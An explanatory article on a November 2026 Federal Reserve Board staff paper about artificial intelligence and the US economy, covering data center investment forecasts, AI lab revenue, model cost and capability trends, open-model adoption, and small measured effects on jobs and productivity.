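# "Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy: Current Evidence": The Federal Reserve Board Staff Paper of November 2026

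## What the paper is and what it concludes

In November 2026, four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, the Washington headquarters of the US central bank, published *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of how artificial intelligence has affected the American economy so far. They find that investment in data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, has risen sharply. Consumers and firms are adopting AI quickly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. The companies that make AI models have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's sales. Prices have risen for software and for goods that go straight into data centers, such as memory chips, by enough to push up overall inflation. The effects on jobs look small and somewhat mixed. The effects on productivity across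 the whole economy also look small, and the economists think the recent pickup in US productivity probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content.

### Authors, status and dates

"Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy: Current Evidence" is a 21-page paper by Nick Carollo, Leland D. Crane, Daniel Garcia Molina and Joseph Nichols. The Federal Reserve Board released it on November 12, 2026, as number 2026-074 in its Finance and Economics Discussion Series, which publishes staff working papers. According to FRASER, the St. Louis Fed's archive, the series dates back to 1987.

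Papers in the series do not represent the views of the Federal Reserve. The front page describes them as "preliminary materials circulated to stimulate discussion and critical comment". The conclusions are the authors' own, and the Board's governors and other research staff do not necessarily agree with them. Reporting that "the Fed" has found AI's effect on jobs to be small is therefore an overstatement, because the finding comes from four of its economists.

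Still, members of the group had already published on data center investment, AI adoption and employment. The Federal Reserve Board's *Meet the Researchers* page lists Carollo as a senior economist in the Labor Markets Section who works on occupational licensing and wages. Crane's publications, listed in the RePEc catalog entry *Leland D. Crane*, include a 2025 staff note on measuring how many workplaces use AI. In *AI and Coder Employment* (March 2026), Crane and Soto found that employment growth in programming-heavy occupations had slowed sharply since the release of ChatGPT, although it was still positive, and that weakness in the industries that employ coders did not explain the slowdown. Garcia Molina and Nichols helped to write a 2025 staff study that estimates data center investment project by project.

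The paper came out about five months after its authors finished most of the analysis, in June 2026. According to a detailed report the next day on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), the price figures cover the twelve months to March 2026, the investment projection uses data center projects that companies had announced by May, and the surveys of AI use at work run to early 2026. The paper also describes ChatGPT as three and a half years old, which fits June; by November it was nearly four.

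This hardly matters for some of the findings. Productivity trends take years to establish, so two more quarters of data would be unlikely to change a judgment about them. Adoption, chip prices and the technology itself change faster. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and coauthors that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, models become nearly 60 percent more efficient in five months.

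### What it covers

"Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy: Current Evidence" examines the "current imprint" of AI, mainly generative AI, on the United States. It mentions several possible later effects but treats them as beyond its scope. Productivity growth may rise further as companies complete their data centers and workers learn to use the tools. Demand may shift between types of worker, and the mix of tasks within jobs may change. Higher productivity could also cut costs and so ease inflation. The paper still looks ahead in several places. According to 金融界, it includes a projection of data center investment to the end of 2027. It also says that prices of some goods important for data centers may rise further for a time, and its sections on employment and productivity cover research on both anticipated and observed effects.

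The paper first covers AI companies, then the data centers they build or rent and the risks of building so many. It then turns to the revenue of AI providers and the spread of AI tools through the economy, followed by prices (briefly), employment and productivity. The evidence is weaker in the later sections. Investment can be tracked through building plans and company accounts, but the assessment of employment and productivity rests mostly on other people's research, because no statistic records the jobs AI removed or the hours it saved.

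### GDP, productivity and the PCE price index

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything newly produced inside a country in a given period. One way to calculate it is to add up spending:

GDP = household consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other terms already include spending on foreign goods. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data center, of which $60 million pays for servers from abroad and $40 million for American construction work. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. The economist Jason Furman writes in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026) that imports "do not add to U.S. GDP". A huge investment can therefore make only a modest contribution to GDP.

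The authors use a different measure, gross output, to show how large the AI companies have become. Gross output is an industry's total sales, including the value of inputs it bought from others. If an AI company charges a software firm $10 for the use of its model, and the software firm sells the finished product for $30, the two together record $40 of gross output, although customers received only $30 worth of software. A share of the software industry's gross output is therefore not a share of GDP. Researchers have to infer AI's share of GDP from broader categories because the national accounts have no line item for AI, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis points out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*.

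Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, calculate its growth for an industry like this:

productivity growth = change in log(real value added) − change in log(employment × average weekly hours)

Real value added is an industry's output minus the inputs it bought, adjusted for price changes. Small changes in the logarithms are approximately percentage changes, so if real value added grows by 3 percent and total hours by 1 percent, productivity grows by about 2 percent. This calculation does not identify the cause, which could be better software, newer machines, or a shift of workers from less productive firms to more productive ones.

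The PCE (personal consumption expenditures) price index tracks the prices of what households consume, and the Federal Reserve uses it to define its 2 percent inflation target. "Headline" inflation covers everything in the index, while "core" inflation leaves out food and energy. Each category counts in proportion to its share of spending, so an 8 percent price rise in a category that makes up 1 percent of spending adds 0.08 percentage points to headline inflation. The index does not include memory chips that data centers buy, so their prices affect it only by making things that households buy, such as laptops, more expensive.

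### Large effects later, small effects now

Although they find little effect on productivity so far, Carollo and colleagues write that AI will probably have "large and persistent productivity effects". They regard AI as a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Governor Michael Barr gave the steam engine, electricity and personal computers as examples in a speech that the Federal Reserve Board (2026) published in February. Such technologies add to productivity growth for many years, but an ordinary invention does so only temporarily. Fortune (2025) quotes Board economists on the light bulb, which raised output per hour permanently but stopped adding to growth once the market was full.

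The authors rely on *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, for the claim that AI has all three marks, and briefly give their own reasons. Adoption is high and growing. Inventors are developing related products, including coding assistants, search tools and chips. The core models are rapidly becoming cheaper and able to complete longer software tasks. AI also seems to be speeding up research in general, which could raise productivity in another way. As examples, the authors cite what they call the "recent apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and the use of AlphaFold in protein science and of AI coding tools in AI research itself.

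Of the three marks, improvement has the strongest support. Wide diffusion is more debatable, because the same authors report that most firms make little or no use of AI, and a tool can reach many people while affecting little of their work. None of the marks measures productivity, and a technology could show all three before it had any visible effect on output per hour.

Arithmetic explains some of the gap between present and future. According to 金融界, only about 10 percent of workers use AI at work every day. If those workers were as productive as everyone else beforehand, AI raises their output per hour by 10 percent, and nobody else's output changes, then output per hour across the economy rises by about 1 percent. Over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from other changes in productivity.

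Even a gain of that size may not carry over to the whole firm. Soto and colleagues observe that experiments usually measure single tasks, such as how fast a programmer produces code, and that a 10 percent gain on one task need not make the firm 10 percent more productive. If testing and approval take as long as before, the product ships on nearly the same day. According to 金融界's account, they argue that to get more out of AI, firms may have to bring it into their core production, reorganize, and spend on training and management. While firms do this work, measured productivity can even fall, because the costs arrive before the benefits. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), illustrates this dip and later rise with the "productivity J-curve", an idea of the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson.

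The historical record also suggests that the gains from AI will come slowly. Baily and colleagues call integrating revolutionary technologies into the economy "a protracted process", and Horwich (2026), in the Minneapolis Fed explainer *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, expects the gains to meet frictions and take time.

So the two parts of the paper's position are consistent, but the explanation makes the forecast hard to test. If long delays are normal, weak productivity figures in 2026 do not count for or against large effects later, because an economy heading for a large gain could look much the same at this stage as one that will only ever see a small gain. The expectation of large effects rests on the history of earlier technologies and the pace at which models improve, and hardly at all on US productivity data.

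### The July 2026 staff note

On July 17, four months before the paper appeared, Soto and colleagues proposed a way to tell how far the process has gone. Their note appeared in FEDS Notes, a Board series of shorter, less technical articles that likewise give only their authors' views. They sort public data into three groups, matching the stages they expect a general purpose technology to go through: first it becomes more capable and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only after that do productivity and employment respond.

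| Group | Indicator | Reading in mid-2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and costs | Length of software task, in human expert time, that a model completes half the time | Doubling every several months | Shows what is feasible, not what is worth paying for |
| Capabilities and costs | Cost of leading AI chips per unit of computing | Steep fall over recent years | Leaves out memory and the cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems |
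| Investment and adoption | Capital spending of large technology companies | Booming | Includes spending unrelated to AI and misses leased data centers |
| Investment and adoption | Share of firms that use AI, from a Census Bureau survey | Rising, and generally higher among larger firms | Does not show how much they use it |
| Productivity and labor | Productivity growth in industries with high, medium and low AI exposure | Higher in exposed industries, but trends are steady in all three | Exposed industries may have differed before AI |
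| Productivity and labor | Unemployment by age, layoffs and job openings | Overall unemployment moderate; early evidence of slower hiring of the young | Changes may have other causes |

AI exposure here means the extent to which AI could do or assist the tasks in a line of work, whether or not it does so yet. The high-exposure group consists of information, finance, and professional and business services, while the low-exposure group includes construction and utilities. Technology companies' capital spending can be a very limited measure of AI investment. Amazon consistently spends the most of these companies, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves its warehouses and deliveries.

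Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits "a buildout phase rather than the onset of broad-based displacement". That agrees closely with the November paper, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two teams had no ties. Soto and Crane have written together, Crane commented on the July note, and both teams thank David Byrne, who also coauthored the study the November paper relies on to call AI a general purpose technology.

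The note's more distinctive contribution is a list of three changes that might show the economy leaving the buildout phase: a lasting shift in employment among the groups most exposed to AI, a link between capital spending and productivity gains, and a widening gap in productivity growth between high-exposure and low-exposure industries. Soto and colleagues warn that such a gap could also open for reasons unrelated to AI.

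## The companies that build and sell AI models

A handful of companies dominate the development of AI models in the United States. Carollo and colleagues call them AI labs and list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI. The labs need large amounts of computing capacity. They build some of it and buy or lease the rest, chiefly from hyperscalers, the cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large data centers. The labs and hyperscalers overlap, since Google owns both a leading lab and a large cloud business. Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers and newer cloud companies to make $946 billion in capital investments in 2026, according to 金融界.

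The labs also face competition from open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies develop many of them.

### Research, training and inference

The labs use computing capacity for research, training and inference. In research, they test new data and algorithms, often in many small experimental training runs, to make models more capable or cheaper to train or serve to customers. They then use the methods that work in a single large training run, which produces the new model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit the data. Carollo and colleagues write that the initial training of one state-of-the-art model can occupy tens of thousands of interconnected GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests.

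A lab pays for research and training, including failed experiments, before it sells anything. If it spends $1 billion to develop a model and charges 2 cents for a request that costs 1 cent to answer, it must answer 100 billion requests to recover the money. A lab with ten times as many customers recovers it ten times faster, which helps explain why so few companies compete at the top.

AI developers also have little time to recover what they spend on a model. If a rival can match last year's model at a fraction of the running cost, the older model's price falls.

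### How quickly models become cheaper to run

The estimate that algorithms make models three times as efficient each year comes from prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run AI models on three tests: graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and real software repairs. They multiplied the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that each model processed by the lowest price on offer, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted this equation to each test:

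log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time + error

Performance is the model's score, rescaled so that going from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. The coefficient β₂ measures how much the cost of a model of constant quality changes each year. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, that cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year.

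Better algorithms explain only part of the fall, because chips also became cheaper and competition reduced profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any cloud company can offer, so none can charge much more than its costs. Costs for these models fell roughly fourfold a year. To remove the effect of chips, they divided that figure by the yearly improvement in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold, which left about a threefold yearly improvement from algorithms.

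The direction of this estimate is much more certain than its size. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the figure for the science questions at 3.22, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. It also objects that the estimate rests on two tests and a small set of open models over a short period, and that other measures of efficiency show much faster progress.

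Although models of a given quality became cheaper, the cost of running the newest and best models on these tests rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year over the same period, because the models were larger and generated more text while reasoning. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per test. Customers who always want the best model therefore pay more, and the labs need more data centers to serve them, while customers content with last year's quality pay far less.

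### How long a task models can complete

For progress in capability, Carollo and colleagues cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model, normally six times each, and fits a curve to the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's "50 percent time horizon" is the human working time at which the curve predicts success half the time. In simplified form:

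probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. With b equal to 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80 percent of one-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task a model can do, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

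In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 197 days since 2019 and about every 131 days since 2023, the latter equivalent to nearly sevenfold growth a year. By May, the best models had exceeded the test's range. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because it had too few tasks that long.

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. About four months earlier, in July, Soto and colleagues had written that a full workweek of such tasks "could be achieved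 within years".

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

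Progress can also be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

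The larger doubt is whether the models do as well on ordinary work. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The models did worse on tasks in the November update that require judgment. In one, they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Such a gap would help explain why Carollo and colleagues find small productivity effects despite rapid progress on tests.

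### AI as a research tool

The paper's three examples of AI speeding up research differ a good deal. AlphaFold, a specialized scientific system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is older than ChatGPT. The Navier–Stokes result is so recent that it must have been added after most of the paper's analysis was finished in June.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on September 8, an internal AI system proved that such a flow can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving finite values. The company also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes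 Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours and used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has described the question as apparently settled but has not awarded its $1 million Millennium Prize, according to 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026). The institute's rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years. OpenAI has said it will not claim the money.

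Mathematicians still disagree over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI said its researchers and agents saw none of that work before its public release. It also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute also matters to the economic argument, because a result that relies more on unpublished human work is weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up research.

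The third example, AI coding tools that accelerate AI research, affects the labs most directly, and newer evidence supports it. METR spent several months investigating the question at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically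 accelerated progress.

If the finding is right, the labs' products will improve faster than the trends up to 2025 suggest. Research in other industries may not have sped up as much. AI labs employ many programmers, know the tools unusually well, and can test an idea by running code, while a drug company still has to wait for clinical trials.

### Who uses open models

Open models could weaken the labs' position, since a company that can run a good model itself has less reason to pay for access to someone else's. Carollo and colleagues think open models are gaining market share but that few Americans use them so far. In a March 2026 poll by the research group Epoch AI, fewer than 6 percent of consumers who use AI used an open model. Among businesses in data from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, fewer than 6 percent use the platforms associated with open models, a modest rise since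 the start of the year.

OpenRouter and Vercel, by contrast, recorded large recent gains for open models. Both are routing platforms, which let customers send requests to many models through one service, often to find a low price. Carollo and colleagues note that these platforms tend to attract sophisticated, heavy users of AI, and suggest that these users' choices may be an early sign of what others will do.

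The sources differ partly because some count firms and others count tokens. If 95 of 100 firms process 1 million tokens each with a closed model, and the other 5 process 20 million each with an open model, open models have 5 percent of the firms but slightly more than half of the tokens. The routing platforms also leave out everyone who buys directly from a lab, so their figures probably overstate the market share of open models. Payment data may understate it, because a firm that downloads an open model and runs it on rented Amazon servers pays Amazon, and its accounts may not show an AI purchase.

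Both kinds of data can therefore be right. The surveys and payment records are the better guide to how many Americans use open models. The routing data are more useful for judging how much price pressure the labs face, because a few heavy users can account for a large part of the labs' sales.

### Revenue and gross output

The labs' revenue has grown extremely fast. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so this is about $8.3 billion a month. A fast-growing company's annualized revenue is well above its actual revenue over the past year. If the two companies' monthly revenue had doubled steadily over the twelve months to July, for example, they would have taken in about $72 billion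 in that time. The $100 billion also excludes Google DeepMind and Meta, whose AI revenue is mixed with that of much larger businesses.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that firms producing AI models now account for a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. That share can greatly overstate what these firms add to GDP, because an AI lab pays much of its revenue to the companies that supply its computing. In this invented example, a cloud company sells computing to a lab, the lab sells access to its model to a software firm, and the software firm sells a finished product to households. For simplicity, the cloud company buys nothing from anyone else.

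| Company | Sales (gross output) | Inputs bought from others | Value added (contribution to GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $80 | $0 | $80 |
| AI lab | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Software firm | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| Total | $330 | $180 | $150 |

GDP rises by $150, the amount households pay for the product. If the software industry consists of the lab and the software firm, its gross output is $250, and the lab accounts for 40 percent of that. But the lab contributes only $20 of the $150 of GDP, or 13 percent, because most of its revenue goes to the cloud company and counts as that company's value added.

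The labs' revenue is good evidence that customers want their products, but weaker evidence of how much those products raise total output. If the software firm in the example spent $100 on the AI model instead of on an input from another American supplier, and sold the same product at the same price, the lab's sales would rise by $100 but the software firm's contribution to GDP would not change.

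## Data center investment and how it is forecast

AI labs and cloud companies build data centers to meet their need for computing, and published figures for the cost range from about $100 billion a year to well over $1 trillion. Much of the spread comes from mixing up announced plans, construction under way, investment in the national accounts, and technology companies' capital spending.

### Four ways to count a data center

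Suppose a company announces a $10 billion data center in Texas, with $3 billion for the buildings and $7 billion for the equipment inside. Announced plans rise by $10 billion immediately, even though the company may never build anything. If building goes ahead, the Census Bureau's construction figures include the $3 billion month by month, as crews do the work. The national accounts also include the buildings, and add the $7 billion of equipment when the company buys it. The company's capital spending also comes to $10 billion, spread over several years, but that measure would include a data center in Spain too, which the three US measures leave out. If a developer builds the Texas site and rents it to the company, the cost of the buildings appears in the developer's accounts instead.

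Plans for new US data centers came to more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024, according to Carollo and colleagues, as reported by 金融界. Construction spending is about a tenth as large, reaching an annualized $105.2 billion in October 2026, according to Peck's *Data center boom stays red-hot* (2026). That figure excludes servers and racks, as Downing notes in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (2026). Company capital spending is far larger than construction spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025, and projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's Brookings Institution paper, *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026).

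In its coverage of the Federal Reserve staff paper, 金融界 follows the paper's projection with estimates from Morgan Stanley, which expects capital spending by hyperscalers and newer cloud companies to rise to $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028. The article credits these estimates to the bank, and nothing in it suggests that they come from the paper. They measure company spending instead of US projects, and they run a year past the end of the paper's projection. The $1.66 trillion figure is therefore almost certainly not a Federal Reserve staff forecast.

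Investment in the national accounts is the hardest of the four to read off, because the accounts have no single category for data centers. The 2025 staff study that Garcia Molina and Nichols helped to write, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues' *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), gets around this as follows:

data center investment = data center structures + (investment in computer equipment − its 2015–2022 trend)

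The trend represents what businesses would have spent on computers without the boom, including office laptops and printers. All spending above the trend counts as data center equipment. The measure misses specialized data center software and equipment that companies assemble for themselves, and it would wrongly include a sudden rise in laptop purchases. Soto and colleagues add that these estimates may become less reliable over time, as other changes affect how many computers businesses buy.

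Furman uses a very similar measure that also includes communications equipment, and finds that above-trend spending reached 1.3 percent of GDP, or about $440 billion annualized, in the third quarter of 2026. Furman's total of roughly $840 billion is not comparable with forecasts of data center investment, because it includes computers and communications equipment that businesses would have bought anyway.

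### From project plans to spending

Brandsaas and colleagues forecast data center investment from records of individual projects. Official investment figures are published months late, and a forecast based on past trends will miss a sudden boom. The project records come from Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks building projects, and give each project's location, cost and stage from 2003 to September 2025. The costs appear to cover equipment as well as buildings, which the researchers confirmed for the largest recent projects by comparing the records with costs they found online.

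They then worked out what had happened to about 1,700 earlier projects. Developers abandoned 33 percent of them, where "abandoned" includes any project that spent four years in planning without starting. The rest took 11 months on average to go from plan to construction. How long construction lasted depended on cost:

months of construction = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(cost in billions of dollars)

By this formula, a $10 million project takes about 9 months, a $1 billion project 19 months and a $10 billion project 24 months.

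The next step is to spread each project's cost evenly over its construction period. A $1 billion project adds about $52 million a month for 19 months, and total investment in any month is the sum for all projects under construction. Because a third of planned projects are never built, a newly announced $1 billion project adds an average of about $35 million a month to the forecast during its expected construction period. Spreading the cost evenly is a compromise, because builders do most of their work early but much of the equipment goes in later. For projects that cost more than $100 million and take over three years, the Census Bureau estimates that builders do about half the work in the first year and 90 percent by the end of the second.

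Finally, Brandsaas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, slightly varying the abandonment rate and construction times in each and randomly selecting which projects developers would abandon. The average result closely matched the investment measure from the national accounts over the recent past. This check is only partly independent, because the Census Bureau draws its sample of construction projects from Dodge's records. But the equipment figures, which make up the larger part of the total, come from elsewhere, so the match is still meaningful.

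The method's main weakness is that today's projects are far larger than the earlier ones it is based on. The earlier projects cost $100 million on average, while those announced in the first nine months of 2025 averaged almost $2 billion. Only 48 of the projects above $250 million had recorded start and completion dates. Large projects took 15 months to reach construction instead of 11, though the difference was not statistically significant. The simulations use the shorter time for every project, so if very large sites take longer, the spending will come later than forecast.

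### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In the average simulation, data center investment rose from an annualized rate of about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $180 billion a year later and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The middle 90 percent of simulations for the second quarter of 2026 ranged from about $240 billion to $450 billion. Much of this range comes from a few very large projects, such as the Stargate sites planned for OpenAI. The results form two clusters, with the higher one made up of simulations in which those projects go ahead.

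The first year of such a forecast depends mostly on plans that companies have already announced, while later years depend increasingly on plans they have yet to make. Brandsaas and colleagues therefore calculated three scenarios, in which new plans arrive at their average pace between January 2024 and September 2025, a quarter of that pace, or twice that pace.

| Scenario | Investment in late 2026 (annualized) | Investment in late 2027 (annualized) |
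|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, a quarter of the earlier pace | $413 billion | $357 billion |
| 2025 study, same pace | $464 billion | $612 billion |
| 2025 study, twice the pace | $526 billion | $921 billion |
| 2026 paper, neutral scenario | not reported | more than $880 billion |

The study's summary rounds the range for 2027 to between $360 billion and $930 billion. Investment holds up fairly well even in the lowest scenario, because projects already in planning would keep builders busy for several years.

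The last row comes from 金融界, which puts the projected investment at more than 2 percent of GDP. The new middle case is 44 percent above the old middle case and within 5 percent of the old upper case.

The most likely reason the forecast rose from $612 billion to $880 billion is that companies were announcing new plans faster. The old scenario's "same pace" was an average that included 2024, when companies announced much less. They announced almost $300 billion of plans in 2024 and a little over $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which averages about $57 billion a month, but the 2025 months alone averaged more than $100 billion. In the old scenarios, doubling the pace adds $309 billion to investment at the end of 2027, so reaching $880 billion would take about 1.9 times the old pace, or some $107 billion of new plans a month. The old method would therefore produce roughly the new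 number if announcements continued as in the first nine months of 2025. This assumes that "neutral" in the 2026 paper again means a continuation of the recent pace. The reported totals are too rounded to show whether plans kept up that pace after September 2025.

Higher prices may also explain part of the increase. Both forecasts are in current dollars, so more expensive chips raise the cost of a planned data center even if its computing power stays the same.

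The newer projection also has a firmer basis, because more of the relevant announcements had already been made. Projects typically wait 11 months between plan and construction, so announcements up to about January 2027 can affect spending at the end of that year. Sixteen months of those announcements were still to come in September 2025, but only eight months' worth remained by May 2026, the cutoff for the newer projection.

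Van Nieuwerburgh instead multiplies electrical capacity by its cost. A 200-megawatt data center campus costs about $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 later, which implies $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, this would be larger than the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Investment would also have to keep rising well after 2027, since even $880 billion is only about 2.6 percent of today's GDP.

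### What official data have shown since

Data through early 2026 suggest that the 2025 forecast was about right or slightly low. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026) shows that investment in computer equipment rose from an annual rate of $186 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $326 billion a year later. That increase of $139 billion includes some ordinary growth, while the simulated increase was about $120 billion for data centers, including buildings. In an April update, the bureau estimated that computer investment in the first quarter of 2026 was 73.3 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies about $386 billion.

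Furman's measure is the most direct check on the old scenarios for the months after June, when Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis. It was $440 billion for the third quarter of 2026, slightly above the roughly $420 billion implied by the old middle scenario. Furman expects it to reach 1.6 percent of GDP, or about $540 billion, by the end of the year, which would exceed the highest of the three old scenarios. Furman's figures are somewhat higher because they include communications equipment, but they clearly fit the middle and upper scenarios better than the lowest one.

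Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, and business investment as a whole grew faster than at any time since 2020. A month later, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure for GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, partly because investment had been stronger than first estimated. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) notes that the revision raised the estimates of both AI-related investment and AI-related imports.

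Construction has sped up even more. Obando reports in *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September* (2026) that spending on data center buildings grew at an annualized 217 percent between May and September, or about 10 percent a month. Peck reports that it rose another 8 percent in October, to 93.9 percent above its level a year earlier. By contrast, the U.S. Census Bureau estimates that total construction spending in September was 2.7 percent lower than a year before.

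These figures allow a rough test of the $880 billion projection. Brandsaas and colleagues assume that buildings make up 30 percent of data center investment, so $880 billion would require about $264 billion of construction, two and a half times the October rate. To reach that level, construction spending would have to grow by about 7 percent a month until late 2027. It grew faster than that from June to October, but by an average of less than 6 percent a month over the year to October. The projection could therefore be met if construction growth slows a little, but not if it falls back to the past year's average. Slower growth would be enough if expensive chips have reduced buildings' share of total investment.

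### Power and equipment

Electricity may be the tightest physical limit. The 200-megawatt campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example uses as much electricity in a year as 170,000 average American households. Its racks of AI chips draw well over 100 kilowatts each, compared with 5 to 10 kilowatts for many racks in older data centers, so existing buildings often need extensive refitting to hold the new equipment. A campus of this kind also needs its own substations and high-voltage lines.

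Limited grid capacity is delaying data center connections and holding up projects in the United States and Europe, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Developers have responded by planning their own gas-fired power plants, but gas turbines are also scarce. Carollo and colleagues report that delivery times for some turbines have lengthened from two years to more than five, according to 金融界. A developer who orders one of those turbines now will receive it after late 2031. On-site gas can therefore help meet the 2027 forecast only where developers ordered turbines long ago or can get a type with a shorter wait.

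A delay in power is especially costly for an AI campus because more than two-thirds of the money buys computing equipment, which loses value as better chips appear. A company therefore has good reason to postpone buying that equipment until it has a firm date for electricity. If it waits, most of the project's investment moves to a later year.

Chips and skilled workers are also in short supply. According to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026), shortages of labor and equipment threaten even prominent projects backed by large technology companies, and some developers are turning to technologies they used to consider too unwieldy. The decline in other construction should free some workers, though not necessarily electricians with the right experience where they are needed.

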